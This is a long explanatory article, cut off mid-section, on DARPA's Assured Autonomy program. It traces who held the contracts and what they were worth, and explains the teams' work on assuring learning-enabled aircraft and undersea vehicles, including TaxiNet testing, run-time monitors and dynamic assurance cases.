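# Who held DARPA Assured Autonomy contracts, what they were paid to do, and which test vehicles they worked on

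## How DARPA organised the program and awarded the contracts

Assured Autonomy was a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) research program on the safety of vehicles whose software learns from data. DARPA is the US Defense Department agency that pays outside organisations to attempt risky technical work. The program's test vehicles included an aircraft, an undersea vehicle and a ground vehicle. DARPA announced the program in August 2017. The contracts with known dates began in April and May 2018, and the longest of them ran to the end of September 2024. DARPA calls an organisation that it funds a performer, and it seems never to have published a complete list of the performers on this program. Anyone who wants a list has to piece it together from contract notices, project pages and the acknowledgements in research papers, and some entries are less certain than others.

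### What the program was for

The difficulty lies in learning-enabled components (LECs), DARPA's term for parts of a system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, such as a neural network that reads a camera image. Sandeep Neema, the program's manager at DARPA, compared two braking systems in *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a slide briefing for would-be bidders. In the first, a driver operates the brakes through electronics, and engineers know how to assure the system's safety. In the second, the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision, using a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns how the car responds. According to Neema, nobody could yet assure the safety of the second system.

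In announcing the program, DARPA (2017) said it would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, to show that an autonomous system's accident rate was no worse than that of vehicles with human operators. Neema's briefing gave figures of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, taken from a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare, catastrophic events, which worry safety engineers most.

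Existing safety standards did not fill the gap. Engineers had developed them mainly for systems with a human in the loop, and according to DARPA's program web page, *Assured Autonomy*, the standards also assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers would establish safety provisionally at design time, then monitor and re-evaluate it in operation as the system and its surroundings changed. The program was to produce publicly available tools for commercial and military use.

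### The four technical areas

Neema organised the work around the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument has a main claim, for instance that an aircraft will not leave the taxiway. Narrower claims support it, and these rest on evidence such as test results, simulation runs and proofs. Neema expected much of the evidence for a learned component to be conditional. A team might prove that the aircraft stays near the centreline as long as the camera images resemble the ones the network trained on. Nobody can know in advance that the images always will, so an onboard system has to keep checking them.

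Technical area 1 (TA1), design for assurance, covered work done before a vehicle operates. DARPA asked TA1 performers for formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification), languages for modelling learned components, simulations that drive a system into behaviour its designers had not anticipated, and ways to generate monitors automatically from a design.

Those monitors belonged to TA2, assurance monitoring and control. A run-time monitor is software that watches a running system and signals or acts when the system leaves the conditions under which engineers showed it to be safe. One kind detects when incoming data have drifted from the training data. TA2 also included methods for keeping a system within safety limits while it is still learning.

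Performers in TA3, dynamic assurance, were to combine the evidence from design and operation in an assurance case that a computer could re-evaluate as the vehicle ran. Neema also expected them to guide the TA1 and TA2 performers and to work with the vehicle's owner to deploy the finished case on board.

The performers in TA4, called platform teams, had to provide a vehicle or access to one, along with design models and simulators. They also had to set challenge problems, which were concrete tasks on which the assurance teams, the performers in TA1 to TA3, had to show that their tools worked. The vehicles and challenge problems had to be unclassified, presumably so that universities could take part. Neema's example was an autonomous surface ship that follows the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea while trailing another vessel, but the vehicles that DARPA later reported on did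 not include a surface ship.

The briefing also set out targets, which Neema labelled as illustrations:

- Verification tools of the time could handle systems of ten or so dimensions (roughly, the number of quantities needed to describe the system's state) and no learned components. By the third phase they were to handle 100 dimensions and four to six learned components.
- The overhead of run-time monitoring was to come down from 50% in the first phase to 10% in the third.
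- The assurance case was to grow from 10 items of conditional evidence to 1,000.
- The number of physical trials needed for assurance, then 10,000 to 100,000, was to fall to a thousandth of that, which would leave between 10 and 100.

Bidders had to propose their own similar metrics, so the figures are a better guide to DARPA's goals than to what any one team promised.

### The rules for teams

DARPA expected to make several awards in each technical area and to choose two platforms, so that the teams could show their tools did not depend on one kind of vehicle. An organisation selected for TA4 could not work in TA1 to TA3, even as a subcontractor. Neema gave no reason on the slide, but the rule was probably meant to stop companies from validating their own work, since the platform teams set the problems and validated the results.

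Each platform team had to plan to support two assurance teams and include options for supporting more. An option is extra work that the government can choose to buy later on terms already in the contract. Assurance teams had to plan to apply their technology to both platforms, with the second priced as an option. DARPA therefore committed to fairly little at first and could add pairings later if the early work went well.

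DARPA encouraged bidders to cover TA1 to TA3 in one proposal but did not require it. Bidders who covered fewer areas had to expect to join an integrated team after the program's kickoff. Prime contractors sign their contracts with the government and not with each other, so a university with a verification tool, for example, would have no contractual right to use an aircraft maker's simulator. The briefing addressed this with associate contractor agreements, in which holders of separate contracts agree to share information and coordinate their work.

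The program was scheduled to run from May 2018 to April 2022 in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, each ending with a demonstration. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), published in January, soon after the first phase ended, describes an arrangement that differed from the plan. The three platform teams were Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. Boeing worked with three assurance teams instead of the basic two: the University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace, an aviation electronics company; and SGT, an engineering contractor. Northrop Grumman worked with two, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. The Army worked with only one, HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California. The paper pairs each assurance team with a single vehicle and does not mention DARPA taking up any of the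 second-platform options.

Neema was still program manager at that point. William Martin later took over, but the date is not known. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office posted on 9 May, lists Martin as project lead.

### From the solicitation to an Air Force contract

DARPA's Information Innovation Office issued the call for proposals, solicitation HR001117S0045, on 18 August 2017, two days after the public announcement. HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), an entry in a commercial database of federal contracting, describes the competition as full and open, with responses due by 19 October. DARPA amended the call once, on 28 August, to clarify that bidders who had submitted an abstract could submit a full proposal regardless of the feedback they received. DARPA received 34 offers and awarded contracts for at least six of them in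 fiscal year 2018.

The Air Force Research Laboratory office in Rome, New York (AFRL Rome) awarded and administered those six contracts, and DARPA funded them. In the number of Vanderbilt's contract, FA8750-18-C-0089, FA8750 is the Rome office's code, 18 is the fiscal year, C marks a contract and 0089 is a serial number. The solicitation number begins with DARPA's own code, HR0011. *FA875018C0089*, HigherGov's record of the Vanderbilt contract, lists FA8750 as the awarding office and HR0011 as the funding office. The funds came from the defence-wide research account, not an Air Force one.

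This was normal. DARPA's funding list for fiscal year 2015 has a column for the "agent" that handled each contract. The agents for one program, Active Authentication, included AFRL, a Navy systems centre in Charleston, the US Military Academy and DARPA itself.

Papers on DARPA-funded work carry an Air Force number because researchers cite the contract they hold, and the Air Force office that signed the contract numbered it. The acknowledgements vary in which agencies they credit. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), by Asaadi, Denney and Pai of SGT, credits only DARPA, under contract FA8750-18-C-0094. The University of Pennsylvania team thanks both AFRL and DARPA for FA8750-18-C-0090 on its project page, *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The FA8750 prefix alone doesn't show which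 agency paid. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists Vanderbilt's FA8750 number as DARPA funding and another FA8750 number as support from the Air Force laboratory.

The Pentagon's award notices for Vanderbilt, HRL and Rockwell Collins (which became part of Collins Aerospace later in 2018) give AFRL Rome as the contracting activity and mention neither DARPA nor Assured Autonomy. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reprinted two of them under the headline *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems*, which credits the wrong agency with the idea. Rockwell Collins's link to the program is an inference, though a strong one. Its notice and Vanderbilt's both list 34 offers and the same completion date, its subject is "high-assurance autonomy", and Collins Aerospace describes its work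 for Assured Autonomy on the program's tools portal.

### Two kinds of contract, and the Vanderbilt record

All three notices describe contracts that reimburse costs, a form the government uses for research because nobody can reliably estimate the cost beforehand. Vanderbilt had a plain cost contract, which is common with universities and covers allowable costs but pays no fee. HRL and Rockwell Collins had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which add a fee that the parties negotiate at the start. For example, if they estimate costs of $9 million and agree on a fee of $600,000, the fee stays the same even if the work ends up costing $9.4 million and the government agrees to cover it. The company therefore can't earn a larger fee by running up costs, but it also has little reason to save. The notices do not separate fees from costs, so company and university totals are not quite comparable as measures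 of research done.

Vanderbilt's contract has a nearly complete record. AFRL Rome awarded it on 26 April 2018 for an integrated design tool suite and reusable software for autonomous systems with learned components. The notice listed a value of $7,196,463 and an expected completion date of 26 April 2022, which matches the program's four-year schedule. At signing, the government obligated only $255,848, under 4% of the award. An obligated amount is money the government has committed, while a contract's potential value is the most it could pay if the government used every option. Spread evenly over four years, $7.2 million is about $150,000 a month, so the first obligation would have lasted less than two months. HRL began with $620,478 and Rockwell Collins with $473,682, each enough for about three months by the same calculation.

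Later modifications raised the potential value of Vanderbilt's contract by 38% to $9,917,853 and moved the end date to 30 August 2024. HigherGov lists the whole amount as obligated. The extension added 28 months to the original 48, an increase of 58%, so average spending per year fell from about $1.8 million to under $1.6 million. The added time may have been for finishing and handing over the work at a slower pace, but the record doesn't include a reason for the extension.

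About a tenth of the total, $957,561, came from pandemic relief laws, including the CARES Act of 2020. COVID Stimulus Watch, a database of relief spending, lists CARES money for a Vanderbilt defence contract with the same award date, which is almost certainly this one. It is unclear why relief money went to research on autonomous vehicles.

HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* shows that HRL's contract also grew, from $9,961,662 to $12,613,504, or 27%, and that its end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024. The higher figure is the contract's potential value and overstates HRL's funding, because the government obligated about $11.1 million and the remaining $1.5 million went unused. The Pentagon notice for this contract describes work on evidence of safety and correctness, then monitoring in operation, then dynamic assurance cases. This closely follows the programme's technical areas, so HRL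 had evidently won work across TA1, TA2 and TA3.

### The prime contracts

How much public information there is about a contract depends a good deal on its value. The Pentagon announces contracts daily, but only those above a threshold. In June 2018 this was $7 million, as shown by the title of ClearanceJobs' reprint of one day's notices, *DEPARTMENT OF DEFENSE CONTRACTS VALUED AT $7 MILLION AND ABOVE* (2018). Vanderbilt's contract exceeded the threshold by less than $200,000, and would probably not have been announced if the university had bid 3% lower. The table uses the reprinted notices for values at award and HigherGov for what happened afterwards. It covers only prime contractors, which sign with the government and may pay subcontractors from what they receive.

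| Contract number | Holder | Type | Value at award | Later value | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA8750-18-C-0089 | Vanderbilt University | Cost, no fee | $7,196,463 | $9,917,853 | August 2024 |
| FA8750-18-C-0090 | University of Pennsylvania | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| FA8750-18-C-0092 | HRL Laboratories | Cost plus fixed fee | $9,961,662 | $12,613,504 (about $11.1 million obligated) | September 2024 |
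| FA8750-18-C-0094 | SGT | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| FA8750-18-C-0099 | Rockwell Collins | Cost plus fixed fee | $7,783,517 | Not found | April 2022 (as planned at award) |
| FA8750-18-C-0101 | University of California, Berkeley (inferred) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| FA8750-19-C-0089 | SRI International (probable) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
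| Not found | Imperial College London | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Not found | Boeing | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Not found | Northrop Grumman | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The Berkeley entry comes from the acknowledgements of *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), where the Berkeley professor Claire Tomlin and two colleagues credit Assured Autonomy under that number. DARPA also named Berkeley as one of Boeing's partners, so there is little doubt that Berkeley held the contract.

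The entry for SRI International, a research institute in California, is less well supported. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (2021) credits the program under FA8750-19-C-0089 and Pennsylvania's number, but does not specify who held which. The first number is easy to mistake for Vanderbilt's because they differ only in the year. If it is correct, AFRL Rome awarded this contract in fiscal year 2019, which began in October 2018, some months after the first batch of awards.

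The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center has no row because a government laboratory would normally receive DARPA money through a transfer between agencies, not a contract. The values for Pennsylvania, SGT and Berkeley may be missing because their awards started below $7 million, which would explain the lack of a notice, but this is a guess. It is a weaker guess for Boeing and Northrop Grumman, because there is no public information on what a platform team cost. The six known 2018 awards have serial numbers between 0089 and 0101. Some of the seven unaccounted-for numbers in that range could belong to the missing performers, though AFRL Rome also awards unrelated contracts.

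Smaller contracts should appear in USAspending, the government's public spending database, but finding them takes a contract number or some luck with search terms. Searching by location could miss some of them. For example, HigherGov lists the Vanderbilt contract's place of performance as Rome, New York, where the contracting office is, while the Pentagon notice puts the work in Nashville. A better lead is the online reading room of Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency, which lists DARPA funding spreadsheets for fiscal years 2018 and 2019. The 2015 list has a line for each contract, with the contractor, the agent, the program and the amount for that year. If the later files use the same layout, they would identify most of the missing holders and show what each received in those two years, but not the full value of any contract.

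## Boeing's aircraft, with UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT

Boeing supplied the program's aircraft and set the problems for three assurance teams. Neema told Inside Defense in May 2018 that Boeing's testbeds would include a modified Cessna and some software-only platforms. According to DARPA, by the end of the first phase the teams had integrated their tools with a small test aircraft and an "Iron Bird" simulation that used X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator.

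The first challenge problems involved taxiing. The aircraft had to follow the centreline using camera images, and to detect and avoid obstacles on the runway. Unmanned aircraft need both abilities at airfields and on carrier decks. Taxiing was probably also a sensible place to start because an aircraft on the ground can stop if its camera is unreliable.

### From a camera image to a steering command

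Boeing called its experimental centreline system TaxiNet. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, and Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe the same sequence:

1. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes a picture of the runway. The network's input is 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers.
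2. A neural network with roughly 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters reduces the picture to two numbers. Cross-track error is the distance in metres between the nose wheel and the centreline, negative on the left and positive on the right. Heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's.
3. A conventional controller, which engineers wrote by hand, converts the two numbers into a steering command. It responds to the size of the error, its build-up over time and how fast it is changing.
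4. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

Only the second step involves machine learning, but the controller depends on it completely. Suppose the network's estimates are always one metre too far to the right. When the aircraft is on the centreline, the controller receives an error of +1 and steers left. It stops correcting when the estimate reaches zero, leaving the aircraft a metre left of the line, and nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake.

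### Berkeley: searching for failures in simulation

Berkeley's main contribution was VerifAI, a toolkit it developed to search for situations in which a system breaks a formal specification. Boeing supplied the taxiing system for the case study. Some press accounts wrongly credit VerifAI to Boeing, perhaps because two Boeing researchers, Dragos Margineantu and Denis Osipychev, co-authored the study.

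A VerifAI user describes a range of scenes in Scenic, a programming language for defining environments with ranges and probabilities. VerifAI picks a scene from the range, runs it in a simulator and scores the result. It can use the scores to choose later scenes. For TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day, and let the system steer for 30 seconds.

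Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. VerifAI converts this pass-or-fail requirement into a number called robustness. If CTE(t) is the cross-track error at time t, robustness is the smallest value of 1.5 − |CTE(t)| over the run. A run in which the aircraft strays by at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one in which it strays by up to 4 metres scores −2.5. Because the score distinguishes a narrow pass from an easy one, a search algorithm can use it to choose which run to try next.

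Many of the test runs started up to 8 metres off the line, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement for these runs. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. Choosing runs at random was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 such runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

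The scores also helped to explain the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off about 1,450 metres along the test runway, where another runway crossed it and hid the markings. It also performed erratically on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, so they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the system passed every failing case they retested, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

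Boeing had not told Berkeley which images it used for training, so the first round was a blind test. Berkeley later learned the training parameters, trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round, which agreed qualitatively with the first.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network in several ways, keeping the training set the same size:

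| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but even the last version usually strayed by several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding intersection images to an existing training set cut the success rate from 82% to 73%.

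These percentages depend heavily on the scenes that Berkeley chose. A taxiing aircraft would rarely start 8 metres off the line and 30 degrees off course, so the original network would probably do better than 55.2% in ordinary use. The researchers drew the retrained networks' training images from much the same range of scenes as the tests, which gave those networks an advantage. The gains are therefore little evidence of how they would perform in conditions outside the Scenic program. Fremont and colleagues said that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, but noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not meant for deployment.

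### Collins: an architecture that intervenes

Collins Aerospace assumed that the network would have undiscovered faults. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, its partners were Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, a software research organisation. Darren Cofer of Collins was the principal investigator.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which requires developers to show that their software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They do this partly by tracing code to requirements and checking that their tests exercise all of the code. Neither technique is much use for a neural network, because its code and millions of parameters do not correspond to particular requirements, and a few tests can exercise all of the code without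 revealing how the network will respond to a new image.

Collins therefore left the network as it was and surrounded it with software that engineers could verify. The design follows ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for limiting what complex functions can do on an unmanned aircraft. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error independently of the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements to work out how far the aircraft has moved sideways. This is the preferred estimate.
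- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with traditional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can also reset the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations from the last good estimate, for use when neither of the others is available.

A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands, NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based on the aircraft's current position and where it is likely to end up. NORMAL lets the network keep steering. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps determine when the system can recover from an intervention.

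The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the software matched those specifications. It also built an assurance argument for the architecture and exported it to AdvoCATE, SGT's assurance-case tool.

For the demonstration, Collins deliberately trained a network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer showed example runs in which the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism works, but not how reliably, because they come without counts of missed violations or needless stops.

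This approach is attractive because nobody needs to know why the network is wrong. A shadow and a poor training set can both make the aircraft drift off the line, and the drift is what the monitors detect. The safety case then depends on the monitors, and Cofer raised the concern that monitors and backups might be no easier to verify than the network. Centreline tracking is a favourable case because GPS and inertial sensors provide a separate check on position, though they would not help an aircraft detect a truck on the runway.

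### SGT: a probability of staying near the centreline

SGT's researchers worked at NASA Research Park, on the Ames site in California, and by 2020 were publishing under the name of KBR, a larger engineering company. Boeing almost certainly supplied the taxiing system that Asaadi and colleagues used, although they did not name the supplier. DARPA had paired Boeing with SGT, and the group's later slides call the system TaxiNet.

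SGT wanted a running estimate of how much confidence the system deserved. Asaadi and colleagues distinguished an assurance property, which is something that ought to be true, from an assurance measure, which is the probability that it is true. For taxiing, the measure was

Pr(|CTE| < 2 m),

where CTE is the aircraft's actual cross-track error, which the system can't observe directly. Professional pilots had helped the industrial partner to set the performance objectives. It is unclear why the limit was 2 metres here and 1.5 metres in Berkeley's study.

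To calculate the probability, the researchers divided the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline. A statistical model called a dynamic Bayesian network estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each strip, using the current image, the aircraft's earlier position, the neural network's earlier estimates and a check for unusual images. Adding the probabilities for the seven central strips gives the probability that the aircraft is within the 2-metre limit. In one example the total was about 95%, which leaves a 5% chance that the aircraft was outside it. The model can also forecast about two seconds ahead. The researchers based that period on how long an aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

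The claim of safe taxiing fails when the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%. Crossing the limit is not an accident in itself, and a lower threshold would stop the aircraft more often. The system turned the measure into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

Asaadi and colleagues tested SGT's model in simulated conditions it had not encountered before, with the aircraft always taxiing at constant speed. One test used a network trained only in clear weather and ran it under overcast skies. When the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line, the network's own estimates showed this for only 1% of images, while SGT's model detected it for 99%. The model also raised false alarms on 20% of the images in which the aircraft was within the limit. With a better-trained network, the model made no errors in three test conditions. The researchers described themselves as "cautiously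 optimistic" and acknowledged that the validation was not exhaustive.

The measure was meant to feed a dynamic assurance case in AdvoCATE, which the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes as a toolset that links hazard analysis, requirements, structured safety arguments and diagrams of the barriers between a hazard and an accident. Engineers usually complete an assurance case before a system enters service. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, proposed updating it during and between missions. During a mission, the monitored data would turn claims in the argument green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty and red for little or no confidence.

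Between missions, engineers compare the number of unwanted events with the number they expected. If they had assumed 10 events in 1,000 runs, or 1%, they would expect two in the next 200 runs and would keep their estimate if they saw two or fewer. If they saw five, they would raise the estimate to (10 + 5) / (1,000 + 200), or 1.25%, and recalculate the risk of an accident. If that risk exceeded the safety target, the system would have to stop operating.

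This rule is easy to follow but doesn't account for chance. If the true probability were still 1%, about a third of 200-run batches would contain three or more events and trigger an update.

### The live taxi exercise

DARPA's January 2020 account also describes an exercise with the real aircraft, in which the assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing and a safety method planned and carried out a route around it. When someone degraded or obscured the camera feed, the software detected this and stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume.

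DARPA credits VerifAI to "the university team", which was Berkeley. VerifAI was used at design time and did not stop or steer the aircraft. DARPA also mentions an "eyes-closed" safety kernel for responding to unusual inputs, such as an obstacle, and credits it only to "the researchers". The kernel very probably came from Berkeley too, because Forrest Laine, Chih-Yuan Chiu and Claire Tomlin of Berkeley published a method under that name in 2020, and Fremont and colleagues thank Laine for help with TaxiNet. The method calculates in advance which situations a vehicle can stay safe from even if it loses sight of an obstacle and the obstacle then moves in the worst possible way.

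It is less clear whose software stopped the aircraft when the camera failed, because Collins and SGT had each built a system with a stop command. SGT had also deployed a display that showed its assurance measure to the safety observers.

DARPA wrote that the technologies could "provably" improve safety, but its account doesn't give failure rates or the number of runs, missed obstacles or false stops. The exercise is good evidence that the tools could run on a real aircraft and respond properly to an obstacle and a bad camera feed at least once each, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they would do so. The proofs Collins described cover the logic for choosing a monitor and a command, which is much narrower than the safety of the whole aircraft.

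### From taxiing to collision avoidance

In the second phase, Boeing's main challenge problem moved from the ground to the air, where an aircraft had to keep a safe distance from other traffic. Cofer listed aborted landings and rejected take-offs as additional problems.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network Boeing built for this. The network learned by trial and error in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, over the equivalent of about three years of flying. Given the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft, it produces a route of 20 waypoints in under 60 milliseconds. It avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. The simulations were also simplified in that they had a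 single intruder, which never changed its plans and whose position was known perfectly. Even so, Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network needed an assurance monitor.

In a diagram in Cofer (2023), *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. Software supplied by Collins predicts where both aircraft will go, assesses whether each route keeps them well apart and selects a plan. The diagram attributes part of the logic to Kestrel. As in the taxiing work, Collins tested the arrangement with an intentionally defective network.

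Boeing demonstrated its system on a full-size Cessna 208 Caravan in 2021, at Grant County International Airport near Moses Lake, Washington. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a joint paper on the flight test by Collins and Boeing staff. The 98% figure comes from simulation, not from these flights.

The new network took eight numbers as input, compared with TaxiNet's 216,000, so it was also small enough to analyse mathematically. Cofer, Osipychev and a Collins colleague examined it with Marabou, a verification tool with roots at Stanford, which turns a question about a network into a set of constraints and searches for a case where the network breaks a given rule. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction. They also found that it did not turn away from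 an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

### Use of the tools in 2025 and 2026

The taxiing problem has become a standard exercise for researchers with no evident role in the program. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated version to study how an aircraft can stay safe when its perception is unreliable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes an image-based taxiing controller among its benchmarks. Because camera images are large inputs, the benchmark joins the controller to a second network that generates runway pictures, which leaves the combined network with only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that account for other variation in the picture.

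Scenic is also still in use, now mostly for work that doesn't involve Boeing's aircraft. *ScenicProver* (2025) extends it so that engineers can combine proofs and test results for different parts of a system. On two example systems, this gave stronger guarantees than Scenic alone for the same amount of testing. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses Scenic to build a benchmark for self-driving cars.

AdvoCATE has the best evidence of a following outside universities. NASA has continued to develop it, including the extension that uses safety cases during operations. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* lists Boeing, Boeing Australia, the Federal Aviation Administration and DARPA under the tool's impact, but does not explain what any of them do with it.

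## Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle, with Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania

Northrop Grumman, a large defence contractor, was the platform team for the undersea vehicle. Its challenge problem was inspecting infrastructure on the seafloor. According to DARPA, the vehicle had to navigate along a set path with no map or earlier experience of the area. The two assurance teams, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania, usually took the infrastructure to be a pipeline. The vehicle had to avoid obstacles while staying close enough to inspect the pipeline.

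The vehicle could use machine learning for both steering and perception. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, described a perception problem that Vanderbilt worked on with Northrop Grumman. A neural network labels each part of a sonar image so that the vehicle can avoid obstacles and follow pipes or cables. Vanderbilt had to verify that small disturbances in the image would not change the labels.

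### Assurance under water

Collins Aerospace's safety design for the taxiing aircraft used GPS to check the neural network and stopped the aircraft when necessary. Neither works well under water, because GPS signals do not reach a submerged vehicle and a slender vehicle that steers with fins cannot steer when stopped. Neema also noted that undersea missions are slow and that problems with navigation, sensing and communications make them harder.

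The project selected the IVER3 for its experiments. According to Alif's *Model Based Assurance for Autonomous Vehicles*, a student report from Vanderbilt, the vehicle is about two metres long, travels at 0.5 to 2 metres per second and can run for 8 to 14 hours at 2.5 knots. At that speed it would cover roughly 37 to 65 kilometres on one charge. Water absorbs radio signals, so an operator can't easily intervene during those hours.

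The sensing is also unreliable because sand can cover the pipe. The vehicle then keeps going in the last direction it recorded, and if the pipe bends while buried, the vehicle may never find it again. Alif described a plan for the vehicle to return after 30 seconds to where it lost the pipe and search in widening circles. Because losing the pipe is a normal event, the software has to handle it on its own, and a safety argument has to cover it.

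### Vanderbilt's toolchain

Gabor Karsai led Vanderbilt's project. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* lists Taylor Johnson, Xenofon Koutsoukos, Abhishek Dubey, Janos Sztipanovits and Theodore Bapty as co-investigators. Johnson's group worked on verification and Koutsoukos's on monitoring. The team's main product was the ALC (Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems) toolchain, which was meant to support engineers from a first design to a safety argument.

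Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* describes how engineers use the toolchain. They first model the vehicle's architecture as connected blocks of hardware and software, using part of SysML, a standard diagram language for systems engineering. A block can have several implementations, such as a conventional controller and a learned one. To collect data, an engineer chooses a version of the vehicle, describes the mission and environment, and sets ranges for the conditions that should vary. The toolchain then runs the simulator across those ranges and stores the results.

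The engineer selects some of these data to train a neural network and build a monitor for it. The trained network goes back into the simulator, where the toolchain records measures such as the vehicle's distance from its ideal path and whether the pipe stays in the camera's view. Verification tools can also calculate the range of outputs the network could produce for a given range of inputs. The toolchain records which data and settings produced each network, so if someone retrains a network, engineers can trace which test results came from the old one.

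The monitor has to check whether incoming data resemble the training data. Vanderbilt's method, inductive conformal prediction, sets aside some of the training data as a calibration set and gives each example in it a strangeness score. One possible score is how badly a second network reconstructs an image from a compressed version. The monitor then calculates a new image's p-value, which is the fraction of calibration examples that are at least as strange as the new image. If 5 of 1,000 are, the p-value is 0.005.

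A single low p-value may just be an unusual image, so the monitor accumulates evidence over time. After n images with p-values p₁ to pₙ, one version of the running score is

M = εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εpₙ^(ε−1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, an image with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, while one with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. A run of strange images therefore raises the score quickly, and ordinary images bring it down again. Averaging over all values of ε avoids having to choose one. Karsai showed an undersea example in which the vehicle lost sight of the pipe, but didn't give detection or false-alarm rates for it.

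The last part of the toolchain is the assurance case. Engineers attach the results of these experiments to the lowest-level claims in the case and choose the rule for combining claims, such as requiring at least two out of three to hold. Vanderbilt also developed ReSonAte, which is used during operation to estimate the current risk, based on the vehicle's state, its surroundings, any faults and the monitors' outputs.

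*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an assurance case that Charles Hartsell of Vanderbilt and his colleagues built this way for a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle. The mission was to track a pipeline and avoid plants and rocks. The argument identifies hazards, with the goal of reducing their risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a common safety engineering standard that does not require zero risk.

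### A proof of obstacle avoidance

In *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2020), Johnson's group tried to prove that a learned controller would keep an undersea vehicle at least two metres from the centre of an obstacle, a box with one-metre sides. The controller is a small network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It receives the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle will come to it on its present course, and its outputs determine a change of heading and a speed.

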